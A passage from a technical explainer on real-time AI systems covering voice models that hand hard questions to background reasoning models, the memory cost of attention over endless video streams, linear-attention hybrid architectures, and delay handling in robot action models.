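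Most of the gap seems to come from whether a model reasons before it answers, so that explanation overstates the effect of speech. GPT-4o answered in text without first writing reasoning tokens, and it scored only about four points higher in maths than GPT-realtime. Later results also fit this view, as more reasoning raised GPT-realtime-2.0's score on BigBench Audio by about 25 points.

Lin and colleagues tested whether more thinking time would help. A "thinking" version of the voice model Audio Flamingo 3 took 15.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.4, and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. But the model got every maths question wrong both with and without thinking, so the result probably reflects the weakness of this model more than the effect of using voice.

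In their most useful experiment, shown in the last row of the table, GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned it into speech. This recovered most of the lost maths score but still fell 16 points short of GPT-5 in text. On questions about long documents, many of which require exact wording, the combination scored 0.2%, against 80.8% for GPT-5, because Llama 3.3 rephrased GPT-5's output. Transcribing the question took 9.7 of the 10.5 seconds before the first response. Software that transcribes while the user is still talking could avoid most of that delay.

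### Passing hard tasks to a background model

Most developers now use a better version of that arrangement. A fast foreground model handles the conversation and passes difficult work to a slower background model, which runs at the same time.

Suppose someone asks Gander, Tencent's system, to plan a trip to Lisbon. Ji, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent*, describe three commands that its foreground model can write:

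1. The first starts a task. The foreground model tells the user that it's working on the trip, and the background model begins to search.
2. The second sends new information to a task that is already running. If the user adds "only by train", the background model can change course without starting again. The user can also ask how the search is going, and a separate copy of the task answers so that the search itself isn't disturbed.
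3. The third cancels the task, or gives or refuses permission for something the background model wants to do.

When the result arrives, the foreground model summarises it aloud. The designs differ mainly in what they pass along:

| System | Foreground model | Background model | What the background model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | Speech model of undisclosed size | GPT-5.5 at launch | The shared context of the conversation |
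| TML-Interaction-Small | 276 billion parameters, 12 billion active, 0.2-second slices | Not named | The full conversation |
| DuplexOmni | Adapted Qwen3-Omni, 0.48-second slices | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Text of the dialogue, video information, state of the task |
| Gander | Adapted MiniCPM-o 4.5, one-second slices | OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 | Transcript of the request and the last relevant video frames |

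GPT-Live-1 shows how much a voice model can gain by calling a second model to reason. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting with Advanced Voice Mode, the single turn-based model it replaced in ChatGPT. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 45.3% to 84.2%. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that take a long web search to find, it rose from 0.7% to 75.2%. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which can call only the quick version of GPT-5.5, scored 31.6% on BrowseComp, according to The Decoder.

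These gains shouldn't be credited to full-duplex speech, because Advanced Voice Mode didn't have GPT-5.5 to delegate to, and a turn-based voice model could delegate too. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, and its safety results are for the complete system with delegation. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPQA or BrowseComp scores for the voice model alone, so outsiders can't tell how much thinking it does itself.

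DuplexOmni provides the missing comparison, for a different model. It divides time into slices of 480 milliseconds, each with six 80-millisecond frames of speech. In every slice, the foreground model produces a signal that controls the background model, a transcript of what the user has just said, and its own text and speech. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexOmni*, then swapped the background model or removed it:

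| Background model | Conversation (FD-bench v1.5) | Spoken reasoning (Big Bench Audio) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| A weaker model | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| None | 65.2% | 22.2% |
| Flash-Lite alone, listening to the recording | Not tested | 58.9% |

A stronger background model improved reasoning by 27 points and barely affected conversation. This is good evidence that developers can improve the two halves separately, at least in this system. But removing the background model made conversation somewhat worse, possibly because 94% of the training dialogues include results from the background.

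The whole system also beat Flash-Lite when Flash-Lite worked directly from the audio. Huang and colleagues think this is because the foreground model organises the input, but Flash-Lite may simply reason better from a transcript than from a recording.

Teaching a foreground model to delegate takes unusual training data, because written dialogues don't record when anything happens. For DuplexOmni, a language model wrote scripts in which, for instance, the user asks for a calculation and then interrupts with a forgotten condition. A second pass marked when to start and suspend thinking, and where the assistant's voice breaks off. About 42% of the examples contain an interruption that resets the reasoning. But DuplexOmni scored 53.8% on Daily-Omni, a test of understanding video with sound, compared with 80.2% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had little video data.

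### What the hand-off loses

Gander's results let us estimate how much using a foreground model lowers performance. Ji and colleagues ran the whole system on FD-bench v3, a test of spoken requests that require tools, and then gave the background model the user's words directly as text.

| | Right tools chosen | Reply satisfies the user | Task fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gander, whole system | 0.76 | 0.49 | 40% |
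| Gander's background model, given text | 0.93 | 0.74 | 52% |
| GPT-Realtime | 0.88 | 0.79 | 60% |

Adding the foreground model lowered every score. Part of the drop comes from how the foreground model decides when to delegate. Another part may come from the scoring, which uses a transcript of Gander's synthesised speech, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. GPT-Realtime, which calls the tools itself, did better than Gander on all three measures, so a split system isn't automatically better than a single model. But Gander had the best timing, taking its turn in all 100 conversations and interrupting in only 8% of them.

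Delegation also depends on the weaker model identifying questions that are too hard for it. In another test, Gander's foreground model could have sent any of 2,052 spoken questions to the background model, but it sent none. Ji and colleagues present this as intended, since the questions were self-contained and needed no tools. But the foreground model got more than half of the questions in one set wrong, and GPT-5.6 would presumably have got some of them right.

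Some information never reaches the background model. A transcript of "fine, do it" doesn't show whether the user sounded pleased or exasperated, and Gander sends only a few frames of video. Ji and colleagues list richer communication between the two models as future work. Thinking Machines Lab avoids some of this loss by sending the whole conversation, and its foreground model waits for a suitable moment to mention results as they come in. But if the user's situation changes in the meantime, the background model receives only what the foreground model passes on.

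### Can one model think while it talks?

Alternatively, a single model could think in one stream while it listens or speaks in another. It would have direct access to everything it has heard, seen and thought, and nobody would have to design a hand-off between separate models.

A model that must respond at once can still think while it speaks. Speech uses three or four text tokens per second, so a model that can produce 50 has about 46 left for thinking during each second it talks, or 460 over a ten-second answer. Lin and colleagues suggest research on models that work out the next part of an answer while the user hears the current one. A model could also think while it listens. A maths question in VERA takes 44 seconds to read aloud on average, enough for about 2,200 reasoning tokens at the same speed. But in many of these problems, what the model has to find isn't stated until the last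 sentence, so some of that work would be wasted.

The multi-stream models from Su and colleagues already do this on a small scale, with up to eight thinking streams. At 12.5 passes per second, eight streams produce 100 thinking tokens per second. Tokens from the same pass can't depend on one another, so the model still gets only 12.5 consecutive steps per second, though it can explore several approaches or watch for several things at once. On the room-swap problem, the extra streams would help only if the model split the list into sections and combined the results.

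A single model also has to be small enough to run live. The main reason to keep a second model is that it can run in the background, where it can be any size and take as long as it needs.

Another option is to add recurrent depth to the core network by repeating its layers, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly does. If a 40-layer network runs its layers eight times, a single pass applies 320 layers in sequence. At five milliseconds per run, the pass takes 40 milliseconds, which fits in an 80-millisecond frame. Repeating layers also preserves more information than writing out reasoning as tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, while repeated layers pass on vectors of thousands of numbers.

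The theorem still applies to a network that repeats its layers a fixed number of times, because that amounts to a fixed number of layers. But with the pairing method, the network only needs one more repetition each time the list of swaps doubles in length. A network that could adjust its number of repetitions could, in theory, track five people through a list of any length without writing out any intermediate steps.

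There is much less practical evidence. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's ability comes from repetition, and Pathway's BDH-CQ, which also repeats its computation internally, failed on lists only a little longer than its examples. Developers also can't read hidden reasoning to check what a model is doing.

### An architecture or a stopgap?

Pairing a foreground model with a background model is a new arrangement of models. In the three systems whose designs are public, the foreground model is an ordinary transformer with a different input format. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes delegation as one of two "architectural changes", but the phrase refers to how the system is put together. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design of the network inside it.

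This arrangement is probably temporary. Foreground models are small mostly because current hardware is too slow for larger ones, and handing questions to another model reduces accuracy. As chips get faster and pretraining improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, a live model will be able to answer more questions itself. OpenAI has already made a similar change, replacing ChatGPT's first voice mode, which chained three models together, with a single model that processed speech directly.

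But OpenAI has now gone back to using several models, partly for a reason that would remain even with much faster hardware. Some questions need 80 tokens of thought and others need 27,661, but users will wait about the same time for either, so something has to keep talking during the longer ones. Robot designers have often divided work between fast and slow controllers in a similar way. Separate models are also easier to update, because OpenAI can connect GPT-Live to each new reasoning model. Developers who use GPT-Live-1 through its API can pair it with their own models and tools.

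The division between fast and slow work will therefore probably last, but it doesn't require two separately trained networks. One large model could do both, with one stream that must meet a deadline every fraction of a second and another that has no deadline. No published study seems to have tested which design works better when both get the same computing power. Either could use transformers throughout, so for now the need to think while talking is a stronger argument for changing how a model is run than for replacing the transformer.

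## Can a transformer remember a stream that never ends?

A plain transformer stores data for every token it takes in. A chat usually ends before this becomes a problem, but a model that processes video and audio all day keeps taking in tokens whether or not anything happens.

### What an hour of video costs

The key-value cache holds a key and a value for each token in every layer. No entry is safe to throw away, because a later query might match any of them. If someone leaves their glasses on a shelf at nine and asks where they are at noon, the model can use attention to retrieve the location only if the cache still holds the entries from nine.

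MiniCPM-o 4.5 shows how fast this adds up. At one video frame per second, its 64 image tokens, 10 sound tokens and, while it speaks, about 4 text tokens add up to 78 tokens per second, or 280,800 per hour. Qwen's published configuration for the core network, Qwen3-8B, lists 36 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

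where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. An hour therefore fills about 41 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's own weights.

| | 1 frame per second | 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 78 | 1,934 |
| Tokens per hour | 280,800 | 7 million |
| Cache after an hour | 41 GB | 1,027 GB |
| Time to reach Qwen3-8B's limit of 40,960 tokens | 8.8 minutes | 21 seconds |
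| Time to reach 1 million tokens | 3.6 hours | 8.6 minutes |

The second column is hypothetical, because Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one to five frames per second. They also say that lengthy live sessions still need work.

Each new token also takes longer to produce as the stream goes on. The network compares its query with every stored key, so the chip has to load the whole cache from memory. A data-centre GPU reads roughly three terabytes per second. At that speed, loading Qwen3-8B's weights takes about 5.5 milliseconds and loading an hour's cache takes another 14, so a token at the end of the hour would take about three and a half times as long as one at the start. A company can load the weights once for many users at the same time, but it has to load a separate cache for each user.

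None of this prevents live sessions of ordinary length. Aero Realtime, from Zhang and colleagues, processed 20 minutes of continuous video on four workstation GPUs with a median lag of 84 milliseconds. Thinking Machines Lab says its system handles short and medium sessions well, but that "very long sessions still require careful context management". It hasn't disclosed how many tokens its model can hold, according to *Built In Conversational Interactivity* (2026).

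Video causes most of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer use, while about 40 million tokens of text and sound might cover several months of work. The second estimate fits MiniCPM-o's rate of 14 tokens per second without images, at which 40 million tokens would last about 100 eight-hour days.

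### Ways to keep less

The simplest remedy is to drop old tokens. With a sliding window of 10,000 tokens, MiniCPM-o could attend to about the last two minutes. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) describes two refinements. Models tend to give the first few tokens of a sequence a lot of attention throughout, so some systems keep those along with the recent ones. Others keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far, because these often stay important.

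Such methods lose details like the keys on the shelf, which were in view for a few seconds and were unrelated to anything that followed. Stacked layers can carry information somewhat further than the window, since recent tokens have attended to earlier ones, but only if some token encoded it along the way.

Compression keeps every token but stores less about each one. Qwen3-8B already does this by sharing 8 sets of keys and values among 32 sets of queries. Without sharing, the hour would take 166 gigabytes. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the 41 gigabytes to about 10, with some loss of precision. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In the models that *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) examines, this vector has 576 numbers, compared with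 2,048 per layer for Qwen3-8B. But a compressed cache still grows with every token. A written summary can be far shorter, though it leaves out whatever seemed unimportant at the time.

A system can also save the stream outside the network and search it later. An hour of video at two megabits per second takes up 0.9 gigabytes, and the cache takes up about 46 times as much. When someone asks about the keys, the system could find the right minute and run it through the network again. This works if the search finds the right clip and the user can wait. It's much less useful for patterns that nobody thought to search for, such as a patient walking a little less steadily each week.

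Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it. Raschka's *Qwen Sparse Attention* explains that Qwen's version uses a small "indexer" to score blocks of four tokens. The main attention then reads every token in the chosen blocks, plus any in the current unfinished block. DeepSeek's version ranks individual tokens instead. Both save time but little or no memory, because a later query may need any part of the cache. If the indexer gives a low score to a block that the query needs, the main attention doesn't read it.

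### Why no method can always shrink the cache

Haris and Onak proved that any method that reproduces attention reliably, even approximately, needs memory proportional to the number of tokens, n, times the length of the key vectors, d. (This assumes that d is at least in proportion to the logarithm of n. For shorter vectors they prove a weaker bound.) Their proof involves two people, Alice and Bob:

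1. Alice has a table of bits with n rows and d columns. She feeds it to the method one row at a time, using each row as a token's value. She gives each token a key that is almost perpendicular to all the others.
2. She sends Bob the contents of the method's memory and nothing else.
3. Bob wants to read row i. He enters a query that points the same way as key i but is much longer. Nearly all the attention then goes to token i, so the output is almost exactly row i.
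4. Bob can read any bit of the table this way. An older theorem shows that this requires a message of about n × d bits, so the method's memory must have been at least that large.

For a sequence as long as MiniCPM-o's hour, the query in the proof would give all the other tokens combined less than 1/280,000 of the attention.

The result also holds when each query needs only a few tokens, unless the method knows something in advance about which ones. Sparse methods still work well in practice because real data, such as video of a quiet room, can be very repetitive, while Alice's table can be completely random. Haris and Onak conclude that good compression has to exploit the structure of the data. Their theorem therefore rules out a method that works on every input, but not one that works well on most home video. The theorem applies wherever the memory is stored. A recording on a disk also grows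 with time, but disk space costs very little.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

A more radical option is to stop trying to reproduce attention. A linear-attention layer merges all keys and values into one table of numbers, S. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the basic update as

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

where v_t k_tᵀ is the table you get by multiplying each entry of the new value by each entry of the new key. To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by a query, q. The result is

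S_t q = Σ_j (k_j·q) v_j

This is the same kind of weighted sum as in ordinary attention, but without the exponential or the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Leaving those out makes it possible to merge tokens as they arrive. State-space layers such as Mamba also update a fixed-size memory, using somewhat different rules.

Entries in the table interfere with each other. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), which makes the table (5, 7). Looking up either key returns the right number. Then the layer stores 2 under (0.6, 0.8), which changes the table to (6.2, 8.6). Looking up the new key now returns 10.6 instead of 2.

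Newer layers use the delta rule, which looks up the new key before writing. Here the lookup returns 8.6 instead of 2, so the layer writes a correction of −6.6 and the table becomes (1.04, 1.72). The new key now returns exactly 2, but the old ones return 1.04 and 1.72 instead of 5 and 7. A table for keys with two entries has room for only two independent keys, so writing a third changes what they return. Qwen3.5-4B uses keys with 128 entries, so each of its tables has room for 128 independent keys. A stream of 78 tokens per second delivers 128 tokens in 1.6 seconds, although the model has 768 tables and doesn't need to store every token exactly.

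Most recent designs also make room by letting old content fade. The full update in a layer called Gated DeltaNet is

S_t = αS_(t−1) + β(v_t − αS_(t−1)k_t)k_tᵀ

where β sets how strongly the layer writes and α how much it keeps. If α were always 0.999, less than 1% of the old content would be left after a minute of MiniCPM-o's stream. The network therefore computes α for each token, and can keep it close to 1 when nothing is happening. Gated DeltaNet has one α for each table. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one for each row, so it can forget some things and keep others. In the experiments that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports, switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

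### What such a memory fails to do

A memory of b bits can be in only 2^b different states, so a model that relies on it can reproduce at most 2^b different strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this to show that if the strings are L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D, the model's chance of copying one correctly is at most

2^b / D^L

By itself, this limit is generous. Qwen3.5-4B's tables contain about 12.6 million numbers, or 201 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the tables could in principle hold almost 13 million tokens, about as many as in a hundred novels.

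Trained networks fail much sooner. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and fixed-memory networks to copy random strings of letters. To learn strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory network. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, every network learned to copy strings of that length. On longer strings, the fixed-memory networks' accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually.

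A transformer can copy a string by finding the last place where the most recent few letters occurred and writing the letter that came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to do this for extremely long strings, as long as no group of letters it searches for occurs twice. A fixed-memory network can't look back at the string, so it must already have stored whatever it turns out to need.

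They also gave existing language models a phone book and asked for someone's number. Pythia, a transformer, did much better than Mamba at every size they tested, even though Mamba had lower loss on ordinary text. Average loss can hide a serious weakness in recall because few tokens in ordinary text depend on looking up an exact detail from much earlier. These models are from 2023, before layers like KDA, so the gap may have narrowed. But the counting argument applies to any fixed-size memory, whatever its update rule.

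### Hybrids: attention in one layer out of four

Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer. As *KVBuffer* (2026) explains, the remaining attention layers preserve the ability to retrieve details, while the linear layers reduce memory and cost. Several recent models have settled on nearly the same ratio:

| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | Fixed-memory layers | Attention layers |
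|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion (3 billion) | 3 in 4, KDA | 1 in 4, MLA |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | About 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | About 1 in 4, full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | About 3 in 4, KDA | About 1 in 4, MLA |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion (6 billion) | 36 of 48, Gated DeltaNet | 12 of 48, sparse |
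| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 3 in 4, KDA | 1 in 4, full |

The best evidence on quality comes from a controlled comparison in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained the hybrid and a model with MLA in every layer using the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task evaluated and needed up to 75% less cache. At a context of a million tokens, it took 1.84 milliseconds per output token, against 11.48 for MLA, according to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026). The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the Kimi team chose the 3:1 ratio by experiment, as the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. There doesn't seem to be a theory that predicts this ratio.

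The evidence from Qwen is harder to interpret. Alibaba Cloud announced in 2025 that Qwen3-Next, the forerunner of Qwen3.5, matched the older Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost and had over ten times the throughput on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. But Qwen3-Next activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and that alone would save a great deal of compute.

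Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes as an early preview of Qwen4, also changes several things at once. Its developers replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones late in training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the model took about a ninth of the training compute of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, beat it on 8 of 14 benchmarks, and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the rest. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of these results came from the hybrid layers.

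Hybrids also work at the largest published scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* ranks the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among those it tested. That is the company's own assessment, but a rival's adoption of Kimi's linear attention supports it. According to *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash use that mechanism.

On a live stream, though, a hybrid only delays running out of memory. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes of both memories in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 linear layers and 8 attention layers. The linear layers' fixed tables take up 25 megabytes. The attention layers' cache reaches that size after 768 tokens, or about ten seconds at MiniCPM-o's rate, and keeps growing. It would be 9.2 gigabytes after an hour and 221 gigabytes after a day. If all 32 layers used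 attention, the cache would be 37 gigabytes after an hour.

The fixed tables also make it harder to return to an earlier point in the stream. vLLM (2026), which makes widely used software for running models, points out that a cache has a separate entry for each token, so a system can cut it at any point and reuse the first part. A linear layer's table can't be divided this way, so the system must either have saved a copy of the table at the earlier point or process the tokens again. This would matter for a live assistant that needed to start a second copy of a conversation from where it stood a few minutes ago.

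To run indefinitely, a hybrid would also have to limit what its attention layers keep, for instance with a sliding window. Its fixed-size layers could keep a rough summary of the day, and it could look up exact details in an external recording. Each of these parts exists, but no one seems to have published a test of such a system on a full day of live video, and none of the full-duplex models described earlier is known to have a hybrid core.

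General intelligence also shouldn't require perfect recall. A shop assistant can't replay the whole day either, but usually remembers the customer who shouted. A good shop assistant also improves over weeks. For a transformer, that may depend on changing the network's weights, which is a separate problem from storing the stream.

### Is a hybrid still a transformer?

There is a good case that a model combining linear and full attention is still a transformer. The processing between its attention layers is much the same, and it still predicts the next token. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* notes that during training, developers process the whole stack exactly as they would a transformer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues present Kimi Linear as a "drop-in replacement" for full attention. Even the linear layers compute a weighted sum of values, so they are arguably a simplified form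 of attention.

The case against calling these models transformers is that the transformer differed from earlier recurrent networks by having direct access to every earlier token. Three quarters of the layers in these models lack that access and work like recurrent networks when generating text. Jamba, a model Dubach mentions in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, has only one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. It is hard to say at what ratio a model stops being a transformer, and Dubach expects the transformer to become one component of a larger stack.

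Hybrids count as transformers if the term covers any network in which positions draw on one another through attention, since some of their layers still use full attention. Under a stricter definition that excludes hybrids, developers have already replaced the transformer in some of the best open models. Either way, the change is smaller than the phrase "new architecture" suggests. The main benefit of a hybrid is that it needs less compute to process long inputs. In theory, some versions of the delta rule can also keep track of a changing situation, such as the room swaps described earlier, for longer than an ordinary transformer can in a single pass.

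Memory is nevertheless the best reason so far for a live system to change its core network, because better training examples can't stop the cache from growing. But developers built these hybrids mainly to handle long documents, reasoning and coding sessions more efficiently. Text-only models have the same problem, although live video causes it much sooner.

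## What do robots, which must sense and move at the same time, show?

Robots are the hardest test of whether a transformer can perceive and act at once. An extra half second from a voice assistant makes the user wait, but in that time the object a robot is reaching for may move. For example, a movement that would catch a glass 0.3 seconds after it falls off a table would be too late at 0.5 seconds. The robot's motors also need constant commands, often 50 to 200 per second. A voice model can say "let me check" when it needs more time, but a robot in mid-stride has to put its foot down even if its model is still computing.

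### From pictures to movements

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a transformer that can already interpret pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots that people steered by remote control. The company Physical Intelligence makes the π models, the latest of which it began offering to outside developers in October with *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). They work roughly like this:

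1. The system turns the camera images, the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints into tokens.
2. A transformer processes these tokens in one pass and stores their keys and values.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, consults them and produces a block of future commands. Each command lists a target for every joint.
4. The robot carries out part of the block, and the cycle starts again with new images.

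The action expert uses a relative of the diffusion method behind Sora. It starts with a block of random numbers, A, and improves it in n steps:

A_new = A + (1/n) × v(A, o, τ)

Here, o is what the robot currently perceives, τ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears, and v is the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to a sensible movement. If a joint's target starts at a random 0.9 and should be 0.4, v should be −0.5, and five steps of −0.1 bring it to 0.4. During training, the correct endpoint comes from a human demonstration.

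The model predicts a whole block because it is too slow to produce commands one at a time. At 50 commands per second, a command is due every 20 milliseconds, and a block of 50 lasts one second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0, with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card just to process its input. A speed-optimised version of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA took 321 milliseconds, enough time for 16 commands.

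### Computing the next block while moving

Problems arise where one block ends and the next begins. The simplest approach is to carry out half a block, stop, and wait for the next one. This is slow, and it makes the arm pause where it never paused in the demonstrations, which creates situations the model hasn't learned to handle.

The alternative is to compute the next block while the robot is still moving. But suppose the old block takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two steers it towards the obstacle.

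Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, fills in the new block as one would fill in the missing part of a picture. In their setup, the robot carries out about six commands before a new block is ready. If it changes blocks every 25 commands, the new block of 50 has three parts. The first six commands are fixed to the old plan, because the robot will already have carried them out. The next 19 follow the old plan less and less closely. The last 25 are entirely new.

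They tested this with the model π0.5 on six tasks for two-armed robots, such as folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. To imitate a larger model or a distant server, they also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time it took:

| | Effect of the added delay |
|---|---|
| Real-time chunking | No drop in throughput |
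| Stop and wait | Throughput fell in proportion to the delay |
| Averaging overlapping blocks | The arms shook so much that the safety stop cut in |

Part of the loss from stopping is the waiting time itself. With no added delay, the robot moves for 0.5 seconds and then waits for about 0.09 seconds. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay lengthens the wait to about 0.29 seconds, so the same movements take about a third longer. But real-time chunking was faster even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes. The robot that stopped to wait often reached a similar final score by trying again, but it did clearly worse at lighting the candle, which allowed no second attempt, and at making a bed.

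These results are good evidence that a large transformer can do skilled manual work despite being slow. But the tasks were easier in one respect, because shirts and candles stay where they are. Real-time chunking keeps the robot moving smoothly during the delay, but it can't respond to anything that happened after the last image the model processed. If a robot starts computing a new block of movements every half second and each block takes 0.12 seconds to compute, the robot can take up to 0.62 seconds to react, which is long enough for a glass to fall from a table to the floor. Starting each computation as soon as the last one ends would cut the maximum delay to about 0.24 seconds.

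Black and colleagues tested throwing, catching and balancing in simulation, where real-time chunking also handled delay better than the alternatives. But the simulated robots used small networks that weren't transformers, so those tests provide little evidence about large transformers.

A later version moves the work into training. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, gave the network the first few noise-free commands of a demonstration and trained it to complete the rest. They randomly varied how many commands they gave, to imitate delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The new training added no parameters and reduced the delay on a real robot from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes about as well and as quickly as before.

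Delay won't disappear, however. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls zero delay "practically unattainable" and predicts that the problem will grow as models get larger and robots need more commands per second. Physical Intelligence runs its models for customers in the cloud, which adds network delay.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Figure's *Helix* describes another way of coping with delay, which the humanoid-robot company introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two networks:

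| | Planner | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 80 million |
| Updates per second | 7 to 9 | 200 |
| Input | Images, joint positions, instruction | Images, joint positions, planner's latest vector |
| Output | One vector | Targets for wrists, fingers, torso and head |

The controller therefore sends about 25 commands for every update from the planner. Figure trained the two together on about 500 hours of demonstrations, offsetting their inputs slightly in time to match the lag on a real robot. The planner and controller are more closely connected than the foreground and background models in conversation, which mostly exchange text.

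The weakness of this arrangement is that the fast network is almost 90 times smaller than the planner. It also receives the camera images, so it can tighten the robot's grip on a slipping spoon without the planner's help. But the robot should probably let a slipping knife fall, and recognizing that may require the planner, which updates only about every eighth of a second.

Figure has since added a third, faster layer for balance. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this learned network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

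### Speech, sight and movement together

A robot that helps people also has to talk while it moves. *RoboEgo System Card* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does both with one core network, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Like Moshi, RoboEgo merges its streams at every step instead of interleaving them. The core produces one vector per step, and three small decoders turn it into text, sound and actions.

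RoboEgo's theoretical delay is 80 milliseconds, the length of one step. This is the shortest time in which the model could respond, and the team didn't measure it on a robot. Five people rated RoboEgo 8.8 out of 10 for responsiveness and the turn-based Qwen2.5-Omni 8.1, and they rated the two about the same for helpfulness.

On a humanoid robot, RoboEgo used spoken instructions and camera images to choose where to move, and was right 96.5% of the time. It scored 97.2% in a guessing game in which it described a hidden picture and made gestures. Both scores are for choosing suitable actions, which is much easier than threading a cable. At one command per step, the model would produce only 12.5 commands per second, too few to guide a hand directly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more precise movements, and that they had to go back to interleaving for tasks requiring fine visual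 detail.

Nvidia's *DyaPlex*, from June 2026, joins two transformers. One is an existing full-duplex speech model, which the team left unchanged. The other uses tokens that represent the body motion of both people in a conversation. Cross-attention connects these movement tokens to speech from the same moment. The team trained the movement half on 4,000 hours of recorded conversations. When they removed the partner's movements from the input, the model stopped mirroring gestures, so it had evidently been using that input.

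DyaPlex shows that engineers can add a stream of movement to a speech model without retraining the speech half. But it only gestures and doesn't handle objects, and neither system comes close to a person's ability to chat while cooking.

### What the best robots of 2026 can do

In January, Figure's Helix 02 emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in one four-minute run. In *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, Ngo (2026) counts 61 separate actions without human help. One successful run doesn't show how often Helix 02 succeeds. Even if each action succeeded 99% of the time, all 61 would succeed in only 54% of runs. According to The Robot Report, the robotics company Generalist gives a similar warning about its model GEN-1, because some jobs need success rates above 99%.

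Google's Gemini Robotics 2 can make a humanoid robot walk across a room, put a watering can on a low shelf and tie knots. It pairs a reasoning model with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the robots still need to become faster and more precise to match human dexterity.

Other systems have got better at learning new tasks. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 can learn a task from 12 seconds of demonstration without any change to its parameters. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a test in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learned to fold clothes on much smaller robots, then folded them with a pair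 of industrial arms on which it had never received a folding demonstration.

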